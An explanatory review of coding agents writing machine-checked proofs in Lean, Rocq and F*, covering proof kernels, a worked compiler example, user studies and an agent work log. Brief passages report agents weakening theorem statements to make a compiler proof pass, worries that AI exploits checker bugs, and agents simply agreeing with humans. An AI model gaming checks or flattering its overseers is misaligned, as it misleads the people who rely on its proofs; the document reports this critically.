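# AI-assisted writing of machine-checked proofs: what agents do, what human experts do, and what this means for oversight

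## How a machine-checked proof is made, and which tasks can be divided

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is software in which a person or a program writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The software checks every step of the proofs. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and F*. Mathematicians use proof assistants to prove theorems, and engineers use them to verify programs. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, has more than two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Leroy recounts in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the first correctness proof for a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can execute, dates from 1967, and that researchers had a mechanically checked one by 1972.

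For decades, specialists wrote nearly all machine-checked proofs by hand. Since late 2025, coding agents built on language models have written most of the proof text in many projects. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, describes two developments of over 100,000 lines each that agents produced.

### Scripts, proof terms and the kernel

Someone who proves a theorem in Lean or Rocq types tactics, which are commands such as "do induction on e" or "simplify using these equations", instead of spelling out every logical step. After each tactic, the screen shows the goals that remain. The sequence of tactics is the proof script. In the background, the tactics build a proof term, a complete expression in the proof assistant's logic. In that logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is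 a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Checking a proof is therefore a form of type checking, and a small program called the kernel does it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions of the logic. The kernel computes the type of the proof term, compares it with the statement, and accepts or rejects the proof.

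The kernel's inputs are the term, the statement, and the definitions and axioms on which they rest, not the script or its author. The kernel checks whether the term has the right type, and it does the same check whether a tactic had a bug, a student guessed, or a language model tried four hundred variants. The Rocq textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.StackMachine* calls the use of scripts "immaterial" to whether one should believe the theorem, since only the checker for proof terms needs to be right.

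This independence applies to the kernel's check of a term, and somewhat less to everything around it. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean builds the project, so a hostile author could try to bypass the kernel's check of a theorem or change how a statement is displayed. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. For these they recommend comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, matches its statement against a trusted copy and can run several independently written kernels on it. F* instead passes proof obligations to an automatic solver, so users must trust the solver too.

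### A compiler for sums

A compiler for arithmetic expressions is the usual first exercise in proving programs correct. *Verified Programs*, a Lean tutorial, does it for addition and multiplication in roughly 40 lines. The version below has only numbers and addition. It starts with the source language and what its expressions mean:

```lean
inductive Expr where
  | num  : Nat → Expr
  | plus : Expr → Expr → Expr

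def value : Expr → Nat
  | .num n    => n
  | .plus a b => value a + value b
```

The first three lines define an expression as either a natural number or the sum of two smaller expressions. The function `value` gives each expression its meaning. The value of a number is the number itself, and the value of a sum is the sum of its two parts' values. So (2 + 3) + 4 has the value 9.

The target is a stack machine, which keeps a pile of numbers and works only at the top of it.

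```lean
inductive Instr where
  | push : Nat → Instr
  | add  : Instr

def step : Instr → List Nat → List Nat
  | .push n, s           => n :: s
  | .add,    y :: x :: s => (x + y) :: s
  | .add,    s           => s

def run : List Instr → List Nat → List Nat
  | [],        s => s
  | i :: rest, s => run rest (step i s)

def compile : Expr → List Instr
  | .num n    => [.push n]
  | .plus a b => compile a ++ compile b ++ [.add]
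```

The machine has two instructions. `push` puts a number on the stack, and `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The function `step` defines the effect of a single instruction (`::` puts an item at the front of a list). Its last line leaves the stack unchanged if `add` has fewer than two numbers available, whereas the machine in the Rocq textbook fails in that case. `run` executes a whole program one instruction at a time. The compiler, `compile`, emits one `push` for a number. For a sum, it emits the code for the left part, the code for the right part, and then an `add` (`++` joins lists). For example, it turns (2 + 3) + 4 into push 2, push 3, add, push 4, add.

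Everything so far is a definition. Lean has checked that the functions cover all cases and always finish, but nobody has yet claimed anything about them. The claims come next:

```lean
theorem run_append (p q : List Instr) (s : List Nat) :
    run (p ++ q) s = run q (run p s) := by
  induction p generalizing s with
  | nil         => simp [run]
  | cons i p ih => simp [run, ih]

theorem compile_preserves (e : Expr) (s : List Nat) :
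    run (compile e) s = value e :: s := by
  induction e generalizing s with
  | num n => rfl
  | plus a b iha ihb =>
    simp [compile, value, run_append, iha, ihb, run, step]
```

In each theorem, the text up to `:=` is the statement, and the lines after `by` are tactics. The main theorem, `compile_preserves`, is that for every expression `e` and every stack `s`, running the compiled code leaves `s` as it was with the value of `e` on top. A test could try only some of these expressions, perhaps a thousand. The other theorem, `run_append`, is a lemma, or helper result, that running two programs joined together has the same effect as running one and then the other.

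The tactic `induction e` splits the main goal in two, because there are two kinds of expression. For a plain number both sides of the equation compute to the same list, and `rfl` closes the goal. For a sum of `a` and `b`, Lean supplies two induction hypotheses, `iha` and `ihb`, by which the theorem already holds for each part on any stack. The tactic `simp` then rewrites the goal with the facts in its list. Done by hand, with the fact behind each line on the right:

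```text
run (compile a ++ compile b ++ [add]) s
  = run [add] (run (compile b) (run (compile a) s))   run_append
  = run [add] (run (compile b) (value a :: s))        iha
  = run [add] (value b :: value a :: s)               ihb
  = (value a + value b) :: s                          run, step
```

The only step that takes ingenuity is choosing the statement to prove. Most people would first write the theorem for an empty stack, since that is where a program starts. That version is true, but induction on it fails because the value of `a` is already on the stack when the code for `b` begins, so a hypothesis about empty stacks does not apply. Changing the tactics does not help, and somebody has to see that the more general theorem is easier to prove. *Library Cpdt.StackMachine* likewise replaces the direct attempt with a stronger lemma.

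Someone who wants to know what this proof establishes needs to read the statement and the definitions that give it meaning: `Expr`, `value`, `Instr`, `step` and `run`. They can skip the scripts and `run_append`. Even `compile` needs little scrutiny, because a faulty compiler would make the statement false and the proof impossible. The statement and definitions, together with the checker and the axioms, form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked theorem to mean what people claim it means. The kernel does not check whether the definitions match what people intended. If someone had defined `value` as 0 for every expression, a compiler that only pushed 0 would have a valid proof.

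### Holes and axioms

An unfinished proof can also compile. Suppose the author of the toy had put off the lemma:

```lean
theorem run_append (p q : List Instr) (s : List Nat) :
    run (p ++ q) s = run q (run p s) := by
  sorry
```

`sorry` marks a hole where a proof should be (Rocq has `admit`). Lean gives a warning and carries on, and the proof of `compile_preserves` goes through unchanged. This is useful for sketching a large proof from the top down. It is also unsafe to leave in place, since Lean implements `sorry` with an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything at all. An axiom is a statement the assistant accepts as true without proof, and an author can declare one openly:

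```lean
axiom run_append (p q : List Instr) (s : List Nat) :
    run (p ++ q) s = run q (run p s)
```

This axiom does no harm because it is true, but a false one, such as 0 = 1, would make every theorem provable. The editor's blue double check mark is not a reliable guide, because it appears beside `compile_preserves` even when there is a hole in a lemma it depends on, as The Lean Language Reference points out. The command `#print axioms compile_preserves` lists the axioms behind the proof. It would show `sorryAx` for the version with the hole and `run_append` for the version with the axiom. For a finished proof, it should list nothing beyond the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

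### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools: it can read and edit files, run commands, and use the output to decide what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that provides the tools, divides the tasks and keeps records. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from the research company Galois, describes the loop for a Lean proof. The agent writes a first version, runs Lean's build command, `lake build`, reads the error messages, changes the proof and builds again. After several rounds, the proof is often correct. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) finds this pattern in most current proof agents.

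If an agent writes the last line of the toy proof but leaves `ihb` out of the list, Lean rejects the script and prints the goal it could not close. This feedback is more exact than in most kinds of programming, because the printed goal still contains `run (compile b) (value a :: s)`, which almost describes the missing fact.

The agents use ordinary tools. Those in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) can edit files, run snippets of Lean, search Mathlib, record their work in their own version-control branches and open issues for one another. Those in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) query the same Lean server that human developers' editors use, so they see the same errors and remaining goals. These tools do not always suit language models. Error messages usually arrive as raw text with line and column numbers, and the models count columns badly. The Galois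 post reports a noticeable improvement after installing a package that let the agent inspect the proof state directly.

### Eight tasks

Writing tactics is only part of a proof project. The Galois post divides the work into five tasks: thinking out the concepts, mapping them into Lean, decomposing theorems, proving them, and debugging. This division is a little too coarse to show who does what, because debugging includes both fixing a script and discovering that the theorem is false, and none of the five covers checking the result. Dividing the work into eight tasks keeps these separate.

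1. Choosing the property. Somebody decided that the toy compiler should preserve values, and not, say, that its output should be short.
2. Writing definitions and statements: `Expr`, `value`, `step` and the rest, and the text of each theorem up to `:=`.
3. Choosing a strategy, here induction on the expression with the stack left arbitrary.
4. Decomposition, which means splitting a theorem into lemmas that can be proved separately. The toy needs one, `run_append`.
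5. Writing scripts, the lines after `by`.
6. Repair: mending a script that fails although the statement is true and the plan sound, as with the missing `ihb`. New versions of the proof assistant or its libraries also cause a lot of this.
7. Diagnosis: finding the cause when a proof fails for a deeper reason, such as a false statement, a wrong definition or an unsuitable strategy.
8. Review: reading the definitions and statements to see whether they express what people meant, and checking for holes and stray axioms.

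Repair and diagnosis are easy to confuse because in both cases Lean displays an equation it cannot close. Suppose `compile` emitted the code for `b` before the code for `a`. The proof would then come down to `value b + value a = value a + value b`, which is true, and adding the fact that addition commutes to the list would close it. If the language also had subtraction, the same ordering would make the machine compute 3 − 5 where the source has 5 − 3. The theorem would then be false, and an agent could keep rewriting the script without ever proving it.

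The tasks also aren't done in the order listed. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded eight experts working in F* and in Verus, a verification language for Rust programs, and found that they moved between specifications, code and proofs throughout. The Galois post describes a typical case. Its author wanted to prove a function associative, realised that the theorem was false because of a type chosen earlier, then replaced the type and reworked the definitions and proofs that relied on it.

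### The price when experts did everything

Two projects became the standard measure of what all eight tasks cost by hand. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the machine code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. It is the toy theorem at full scale. Leroy put the first version at 42,000 lines and about three person-years. As the compiler grew, so did the bill, to 100,000 lines and six person-years in AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*. (The verified core has since reached about 149,000 lines, which one expert directing agents ported to Lean in about six weeks, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, although a port has finished definitions and a finished proof to work from.)

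The other is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is different from a proof assistant's kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of hand-written Isabelle script, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project, including design, documentation and programming, took about 25 person-years. The proof alone took about 20, nearly half of which went into tools and libraries that a later project could reuse. The team thought that repeating the whole project would take fewer than ten person-years.

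Leroy also broke down the first CompCert by lines. The compiler itself made up 14%, the definitions of what programs in each language mean 10%, and the correctness proof 76%. Line counts are a poor measure of working time, since a single definition can take longer to get right than a thousand lines of proof script. Still, only the proof checker has to read the proof, which was by far the largest part. Leroy also listed what a CompCert user still had to trust. The proof assistant concerned him least, and he considered the definitions of the source and target languages perhaps the most delicate part.

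## Surveys and user studies of people who write formal proofs

Jain and colleagues studied how experts arrive at their proofs, which line counts like Leroy's don't show. They modified the editor extensions for F* and Verus to log every edit, pause and run of the verifier. The participants were eight experts at Microsoft Research, six of whom maintain or design the language they were using. Each worked on two small tasks, such as binary search or finding the elements that two arrays share, and one F* expert worked on a third. The F* group wrote the program, its specification and the proof, while the Verus group received a correct program and wrote only the specification and the proof.

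### How experts work by hand

The Verus experts spent about 60% of their time on proof code, mainly loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop. Specifications dominated the first quarter of a session and still took around 10% of the time in each later quarter. When a proof failed, the experts sometimes changed the specification, either to fix an error the attempt had exposed or to make it easier to prove. One expert spent most of a task on a seemingly simple property of subranges, then rewrote the invariant using "for all", and it verified immediately. This counts as diagnosis among the eight tasks listed earlier, because the obstacle was how the expert had stated the property.

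In F*, work on specifications and proofs together took 55–65% of the time, and work on the program took 20–40%. F* expresses specifications and proofs largely through types, so the logs can't show how much of that 55–65% went into deciding what to prove.

Jain and colleagues also sorted the 17 sessions by working style. In nine of them, the experts either drafted much of the specification early or ran the verifier sparingly, and all nine succeeded. In the other eight, they wrote less of the specification at the start and ran the verifier far more often, and three of these sessions failed. Jain and colleagues recommend that proof agents imitate the first group. However, people also run the verifier more when they are stuck, so the frequent runs may be a result of difficulty rather than a cause of it. Verifier runs climbed steeply towards the end of both failed Verus sessions, as time ran out,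 which would fit that explanation.

The same paper tests a small F* agent that plans before it writes. The agent solved both tasks it attempted, one after seven runs of the verifier and the other after eight, while a plain language model had solved neither after 30. Planning may not explain the whole difference, because the agent used OpenAI's o3 rather than the baseline's o4-mini and could look things up in the F* documentation.

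### What people want to keep

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people with experience of formalization which parts of the work they would give to AI. The survey ran from 27 October to 25 November 2025. The team recruited through the social network X, mathematics mailing lists and professors who teach Lean, and a co-author also invited members of the Lean community's chat forum (Li, 2025, *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics*). Forty people replied, but the researchers dropped nine who had no experience of formalization or gave no substantial answers, which left 31. This is a small sample even for this field, since a 2022 survey of Coq users drew 466 responses (Zimmermann and colleagues, *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users*).

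The main questions were open-ended, so the researchers sorted the free-text answers into categories. One author read all the answers and drafted a set of codes, which three others helped revise, with some input from Claude Code. One author then coded all the answers, the four revised the codes again, and four more authors coded the answers too. The original four settled the differences by discussion. Even so, the researchers admit that they sometimes had to guess what a respondent meant.

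The percentages on future workflows rest on the 27 people who answered that part meaningfully. The counts below follow from the percentages.

| What respondents wrote | Share | People (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization | 70.3% | 19 |
| Wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control while using AI | 66.7% | 18 |
| Mentioned AI in proof discovery | 40.7% | 11 |
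| Never wanted to use AI | 14.8% | 4 |

Collins and colleagues also report that only 33.3% of the people who mentioned AI in formalization wanted all of it automated. (A third of 19 isn't a whole number, so the true base may be all 27 respondents, which would make it nine people.)

The 27 respondents were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample of everyone who formalizes mathematics, a count of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 48% and 81%. The coding also counted only what people brought up. Someone who wrote nothing about proof discovery may have had no objection to AI there, so the 40.7% does not mean that everyone else was against it. The survey still shows that in late 2025 many people who knew the work wanted to delegate much of formalization while staying in charge of it.

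In their written answers, respondents were broadly willing to give AI proof scripts and repairs but wanted to keep control of definitions, strategy and the main decomposition of the proof. They were glad to hand over naming lemmas, writing boilerplate, proving small steps and making the tedious fixes that follow a change to a definition. One was happy to write the formal statements and detailed proof outlines and let the AI fill in what it could. Another did not want AI making "high-level design decisions" and wanted to keep the core reasoning, the choice of definitions and the structure of the proof. An expert wanted tools that "follow my design and instructions" because they had learned which designs keep a project maintainable.

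Survey respondents had several objections to using AI, and better tools would address only some of them. The most common complaint was unreliability, which frustrated 73.3% of those who used AI sometimes or always. One respondent would rather work alone than keep wondering whether the AI had found and exploited a bug. That objection should weaken as tools improve. Others wanted to understand the proofs themselves. One wrote that a complete proof they couldn't follow would teach them nothing, and that the "why" should come from them. A participant in a separate experiment by the same team disliked AI writing too much code because they lost their mental model of the program, but did not have this worry about a short proof that compiled quickly.

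Well-known mathematicians have voiced similar concerns about mathematics in general. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, collects several of their essays and interviews but does not treat them as a poll. Terence Tao warns that proofs may be produced faster than people can check, explain and absorb them, and Timothy Gowers stresses the insight that makes a correct solution intelligible. A more practical version of the issue concerns Mathlib, Lean's own library. In the forum thread *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) gives his impression that most Mathlib maintainers are "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write it. He opened the thread by asking what exactly the problem was. He needed a great deal of material on elliptic curves for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and thought AI could probably supply it, though in very poorly written Lean.

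### A trial with and without AI tools

What people say they want may not match what they do. Collins and colleagues ran an experiment between May and August 2025, before the survey. Seven participants, ranging from Lean beginners to experts, each received six problems with ordinary written proofs and had to translate both the statements and the proofs into Lean. They did three problems in one week without AI and three in another week with any AI tools they liked. The researchers randomised which week came first.

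The problems ranged from solving 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) to proving a theorem about Baire spaces in topology. Some were much harder in Lean than on paper. For example, counting the ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with dominoes and single squares is easy, but the problem is awkward to state formally. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without AI. Much of its difficulty lies in proving that a certain point exists, which a human reader would accept immediately.

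Graders marked a solution correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. That gave 42 results, each 1 or 0, to which the researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model. In words, it is:

```text
correct = baseline + effect × tools + participant + problem + noise
```

`tools` is 1 in the week with AI and 0 in the other. The `participant` term shifts the baseline up or down for each person, and the `problem` term does the same for each problem. The model is called "mixed" because it estimates one fixed number for the effect of tools and treats the shifts as random draws, whose spread it also estimates. Without the `participant` term, the analysis would treat six results from one gifted participant as results from six unrelated people.

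Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalization by an estimated 30 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 50), for example from 40% to 70%. Results varied more between problems (standard deviation 0.28) than between participants (0.20).

Because who had AI in which week was random, this result is evidence that access caused the improvement. Neither the survey nor the F* and Verus logs could provide such evidence. The result is an average, and the statistical model assumes the same gain for every person and problem, which is clearly false for the geometry problem. The result also doesn't measure the benefit of delegating more, because participants chose which tools to use and how much to rely on them.

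The result for time is much less informative. Problems took an estimated 6.6 minutes longer with AI, but the interval runs from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost. Participants recorded about two hours of work per problem, and over 80 hours in total, so the data are compatible with a large saving, a large increase or no difference.

The researchers also watched some of the recordings and found three ways of working. Five participants wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI for autocompletion or to look up lemmas, often rejecting its suggestions. Another participant used nine tools, and on the congruence problem asked several of them for statements, tactics and whole proofs. They then deleted nearly everything and wrote a much simpler proof, mostly unassisted.

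The seventh participant delegated the most. On the same problem, they pasted the PDF into ChatGPT and Claude and spent about an hour copying out code and pasting back error messages. Later they asked GitHub Copilot eight times in five minutes to finish the proof, and accepted seven of its answers outright. The proof was correct, but it took about three times as long as the average for that problem and included a comment apologising for its ugliness. This was the only one of the six problems they solved. They also had limited experience of both Lean and mathematics, so it is unclear whether delegating hindered them or made their one success possible.

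These findings describe the tools of mid-2025, which one participant complained were "mostly unable to prove even very simple things". Several participants had to copy text by hand between a chatbot, a search engine and an editor, a task that coding agents took over soon afterwards.

### Studies since then

None of the later user studies compares experts with and without a coding agent. The closest in design is *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), in which seven master's students each did six tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They did three by hand and three with an assistant that wrote specifications and proof hints and retried automatically when these failed. The students succeeded in 85.7% of tasks with the assistant and 42.1% without it, and took 6.2 minutes on average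 instead of 11.1. AI did save time here, but the tasks were short exercises with a 15-minute limit, and the students had six weeks' experience.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 23 participants using a system designed for undergraduates who don't know Lean. The system translates a student's written proof into Lean, checks it, and shows in ordinary language how it interpreted each step. The verdict is useful to students only once they have confirmed that interpretation, so they still have to do the review task, but they can do it without knowing Lean.

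There is one case study of a mathematician working with an agent. In *Lea*, Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) built a system around the preferences that Collins and colleagues reported, and a mathematician used it to prove an identity about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. The mathematician outlined the proof in a few chat messages, deliberately giving little detail, and the agent, running on GPT-5.5, produced the complete Lean development. The work took 28 human messages in all. Most approved a definition or an approach the agent had proposed, and one made a substantive correction, after a sub-agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.

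This only partly fits the wish for high-level control. The survey respondent who wanted to keep "choices of definitions" presumably wanted to make them, while this mathematician mostly approved them. A single case with no comparison can't show whether approval is enough to catch a bad definition.

An experiment outside proof assistants gives some reason to doubt that people can reliably judge formal statements. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions (conditions the function's result must satisfy) written by language models. Half of the postconditions were wrong. One, for a function that returns the elements two lists share, looked plausible but rejected correct results whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. The programmers accurately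 judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones left the programmers more confident than no explanation. People who use proof assistants read formal statements far more often and may well do better, but these studies did not test that.

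## Work logs: who did what in 189 tasks

In the user studies, researchers watched people work for minutes or hours on problems that someone else had set. Xu and Odersky (2026), in *Agentic Proof Automation*, recorded a whole project instead. They used agents to prove in Lean that the type system of System Capless, a small programming language, is sound. The finished development has over 14,000 lines. After dropping empty and trivial conversations, they had 58 sessions with 513 messages, which they sorted by hand into 189 tasks. A task starts with a request from a human and runs until the agent completes it or someone gives up.

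### What the agents had to prove

Types in System Capless list the capabilities that a piece of code can use, which are resources such as files or the console. For example, a function that prints a string to the console has the type `(String → Unit) ^ {console}`. The list can depend on an argument, so a function that receives a file `f` and returns a logger for it has `{f}` in its result type. Soundness here means that a program that passes the type checker never gets stuck partway through a run and uses only the capabilities listed in its type.

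Xu, Odersky and two colleagues had already proved System Capless sound in Lean, in *What's in the Box* (2025). They used the standard method, which shows that a well-typed program can always take another step unless it has finished, and stays well typed after each step. The new project instead defined the meaning of each type as a condition on how expressions behave in memory, and proved that the typing rules accept only expressions that meet their type's condition. So the proof was new, but the people supervising it knew the language thoroughly.

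They used four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and GPT Codex 5.1, in the ordinary coding tools Claude Code and Codex-CLI. These were the models of late 2025, and the developers of F* credit Opus 4.5, among other models, with making agent-written proofs practical. For Lean, they added only `lean4check`, a small command that compiles a file and prints each error with the surrounding lines of source.

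### From a one-line prompt to 240 lines of proof

One theorem, `step_preserves_eval`, shows how an agent works through a proof. The project describes the running of a program in two ways. `Eval C m e Q` covers a whole run: expression `e`, started in memory `m` with capabilities `C`, ends in a result that has property `Q`. `Step` covers a single step of a run. The theorem connects the two. If an expression is on course for a result with property `Q`, it is still on course after one step. With simpler variable names, it reads:

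```lean
theorem step_preserves_eval
    (h₁ : Eval C m e Q)         -- e is on course for Q
    (h₂ : Step C m e m' e') :   -- one step turns e into e', m into m'
    Eval C m' e' Q := by        -- e' is on course for Q too
  sorry
```

The human wrote this statement, left the hole, and asked the agent in one line to prove the theorem. The agent read the file and the related definitions. It decided on induction over the evaluation, which gives one case for each rule by which an expression can evaluate, and its first edit replaced the `sorry` with a skeleton. In outline:

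```lean
induction h₁ generalizing m' e' with
| eval_val ..   => -- a value cannot step, so h₂ is impossible
| eval_var ..   => -- nor can a variable
| eval_apply .. => sorry
| eval_letin .. => sorry
-- and so on for the other rules
```

Here `generalizing` leaves the next memory and expression arbitrary, as it did the stack in the toy compiler, so the induction hypothesis applies to any step. The first two cases end in contradictions, and the agent found existing lemmas for them elsewhere in the project.

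The agent then filled the holes in the usual way, by repeatedly editing the proof and running the compiler. It had to split the case for `let x = a in b` into three subcases, because such an expression can take a step in three ways. If `a` itself takes a step, the induction hypothesis applies. If `a` is a variable, the step only renames `x`. If `a` is a value, the step stores it in memory.

The agent made 23 edits and ran the compiler 18 times. The first 17 runs returned errors, and the last accepted a proof of 240 lines. This was a long task for the project, where requests to prove a given theorem took an average of 8.3 compiler runs and changed about 83 lines. The human chose the property and wrote the statement, then did not intervene. The agent did everything else, including choosing the strategy, although induction is the obvious choice here.

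### Five kinds of prompt

Other requests left the agent less to decide. Xu and Odersky distinguish five kinds of prompt:

| Kind | What the human supplies | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Only the goal | Prove this theorem |
| Strategic | A proof method or a useful lemma | Use induction on the evaluation |
| Incremental | A division into stages | Sketch the cases first and leave holes |
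| Onboarding | Directions to the relevant files | Read the module's documentation before starting |
| Autonomous | A longer stretch of work | Keep fixing errors until the file compiles |

With a strategic prompt, the human chooses the strategy, and with an incremental one, the human does part of the decomposition. So two tasks in which "the agent proved the theorem" can involve quite different amounts of human thought. Xu and Odersky don't count how often they used each kind of prompt.

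They also kept a file of instructions that the agents read in every session. It covered which command to use for compiling, how to lay out chains of equalities, and which tactics behave unexpectedly.

### Where people had to step in

Xu and Odersky labelled each task with its type and outcome. "Refactor" in the table means changing definitions and proofs to follow instructions in English. The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages.

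| Type of task | Tasks | Completed | Partly done | Failed | Compiler runs (mean) | Lines changed (mean) | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | 51 | 41 | 6 | 4 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 20% (10) |
| Repair broken proofs | 48 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 4.9 | 40.8 | 8% (4) |
| Refactor | 35 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 6.6 | 61.8 | 23% (8) |
| State and prove | 23 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 129.3 | 35% (8) |
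| Answer a question | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0% (0) |
| Chores | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 9% (1) |
| All | 189 | 164 | 14 | 9 | 5.9 | 60.2 | 16% (31) |

The headline success rate of 87% includes tasks that the agents completed only after a human helped. Even if all 31 interventions came in completed tasks, the agents finished at least 133 of the 189 tasks (70%) by themselves. Excluding questions and chores, which involve no proving, they finished at least 102 of 157 (65%) by themselves.

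Repair needed the least help because a broken proof still contains most of what its author worked out. The agent can see the strategy and the lemmas, and often needs to make only local changes, such as adding a case for a new operation. An agent given only a theorem's statement must also find the strategy. When the human describes a property in English and asks the agent to state and prove it, the agent must also work out what the human meant, and may guess wrong.

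The extra help in these last tasks seems to have gone into getting the theorem statements right. Once they were right, the proofs took the same number of compiler runs as proofs of theorems the agents were given, and the agents completed a slightly larger share of them (87% against 80%). This makes sense because Lean rejects wrong tactics, but a person has to notice when a statement doesn't match the request.

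An agent could take on much of this work. In one exchange, the human asked whether the project already had a theorem that every evaluation ends in some answer with property `Q`. The agent searched for 52 seconds, replied that there was no such theorem, named the closest lemma, and wrote out the missing statement. The human told it to state and prove the theorem, and it did so in under five minutes. The theorem it proved was stronger than the statement it had first written, because it also included a condition relating the final memory to the initial memory.

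The groups are small, but the gap between repair (4 of 48) and stating and proving (8 of 23) is probably too wide to be due to chance. The gap between proving a given theorem (10 of 51) and both stating and proving one could easily be due to chance, so the explanation for it relies more on how the work is done than on these counts.

### An unprovable theorem

One repair task turned into diagnosis. The human had added mutable references (memory cells that a program can read and overwrite) to the language, which broke proofs throughout the project, and asked the agent to fix one file. In 14 minutes, the agent made 27 edits, ran the compiler 18 times, and resolved ten separate problems, mostly by adding cases for the new operations.

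It could not repair `step_masked`. According to this theorem, if a program takes a step using only the capabilities in `C`, it can take the same step after everything outside `C` is removed from memory. The new rules made the theorem false because they let a program read or write any cell, whether or not the cell was in `C`. For example, if `C` is empty, the rules let the program read a cell `r`, but it can't take that step once everything outside `C` is removed, because `r` is gone.

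The agent reported that the proof needed the cell to be in `C` and that the rules didn't require this. It left the two cases as `sorry`. The human confirmed the diagnosis and told the agent to add the requirement to both rules. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent could have got the file to compile by adding an assumption to `step_masked`, much as an agent in another project weakened statements in a compiler proof. That would have left the mistake in the rules of a language whose purpose is to track which resources a program touches.

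So agents could diagnose some deep failures by the end of 2025, though they may not have done it often. Xu and Odersky also labelled a task's outcome "problem identified" when the agent found a fault in the specification or the reasoning and referred it to the human. Their results table has no column for this label, but it accounts for only 46 of the 48 repair tasks, so the other two presumably had that outcome.

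Another project that used Opus 4.5 went less well. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalized a large part of statistical learning theory and found three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own checks. One of them used a rectangle to bound an integral from above, although the function could rise and fall in between. Each time, the agent kept leaving a gap in the proof and suggesting larger and larger rewrites, until a human constructed a counterexample. The difference may lie in what Lean displayed. In `step_masked`, the missing condition was a specific fact that the proof needed and the rules did not supply. A false inequality gives no such hint, so someone has to look for a case where it fails.

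In later projects, machines looked for the false statements. Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, describes a Lean proof about charged plasma, for which a coding agent sent lemmas to Aristotle, an automatic prover. Out of 220 submissions, Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28. In September 2026, agents porting CompCert to Lean came across a theorem about floating-point numbers that had lost two assumptions in translation. Wang and colleagues report that the agents found values for which the theorem failed and verified the counterexample in Lean, which justified correcting the statement.

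### What the agents did badly

Xu and Odersky describe four recurring weaknesses. Agents misused tactics whose behaviour is hard to guess. For instance, `rename_i x y z` names the last three unnamed hypotheses, but the agents kept assuming it named the first three, despite repeated corrections and a note in the standing instructions. They also missed existing lemmas, particularly those with unhelpful names or in unexpected files, and then proved the same fact again or got stuck until the human named the lemma.

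Both of these mostly waste time. The other two concern work that the human then had to do. When a proof needed several new lemmas, the agents often got lost, and they seldom began by breaking the problem up themselves. Incremental prompts helped. Ilin saw much the same in March 2026 with Claude Code, which often retried a failing approach instead of reconsidering it. (Large teams of agents have since managed the decomposition of whole projects.)

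The last weakness was a lack of original ideas. When the human discussed the design of the language with an agent, the agent followed the conversation but agreed with whatever the human proposed. This is an untested impression from a few conversations, and a case from June 2026 differs from it. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Shengyi Wang (2026) used OpenAI's Codex on the Rocq proof of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The old proof assumed that no older object ever points to a younger one, which became false once programs could modify existing objects. Codex proposed a replacement condition, that the collector must have a record of every pointer from an older object to a younger one, and wrote the first formal definition of it. Wang judged that the condition was right and accepted it. The collector's code already kept such a record, but Codex turned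 the idea into the central definition of the repaired proof.

### One project, annotated by its authors

The System Capless log covers one project, and the people who supervised the agents also decided afterwards what counted as a task, a success and an intervention. They report no check of these labels by an independent annotator, but they published them with all the sessions, so anyone can check the labels.

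The study also has no comparison group, since nobody did the same proof by hand, and Xu and Odersky don't report how many hours they spent. The earlier soundness proof used a different method, so even the effort it took would be a poor baseline. Their conclusion that agents "substantially boost productivity" is plausible, given that a single prompt produced a 240-line proof, but the study doesn't measure productivity.

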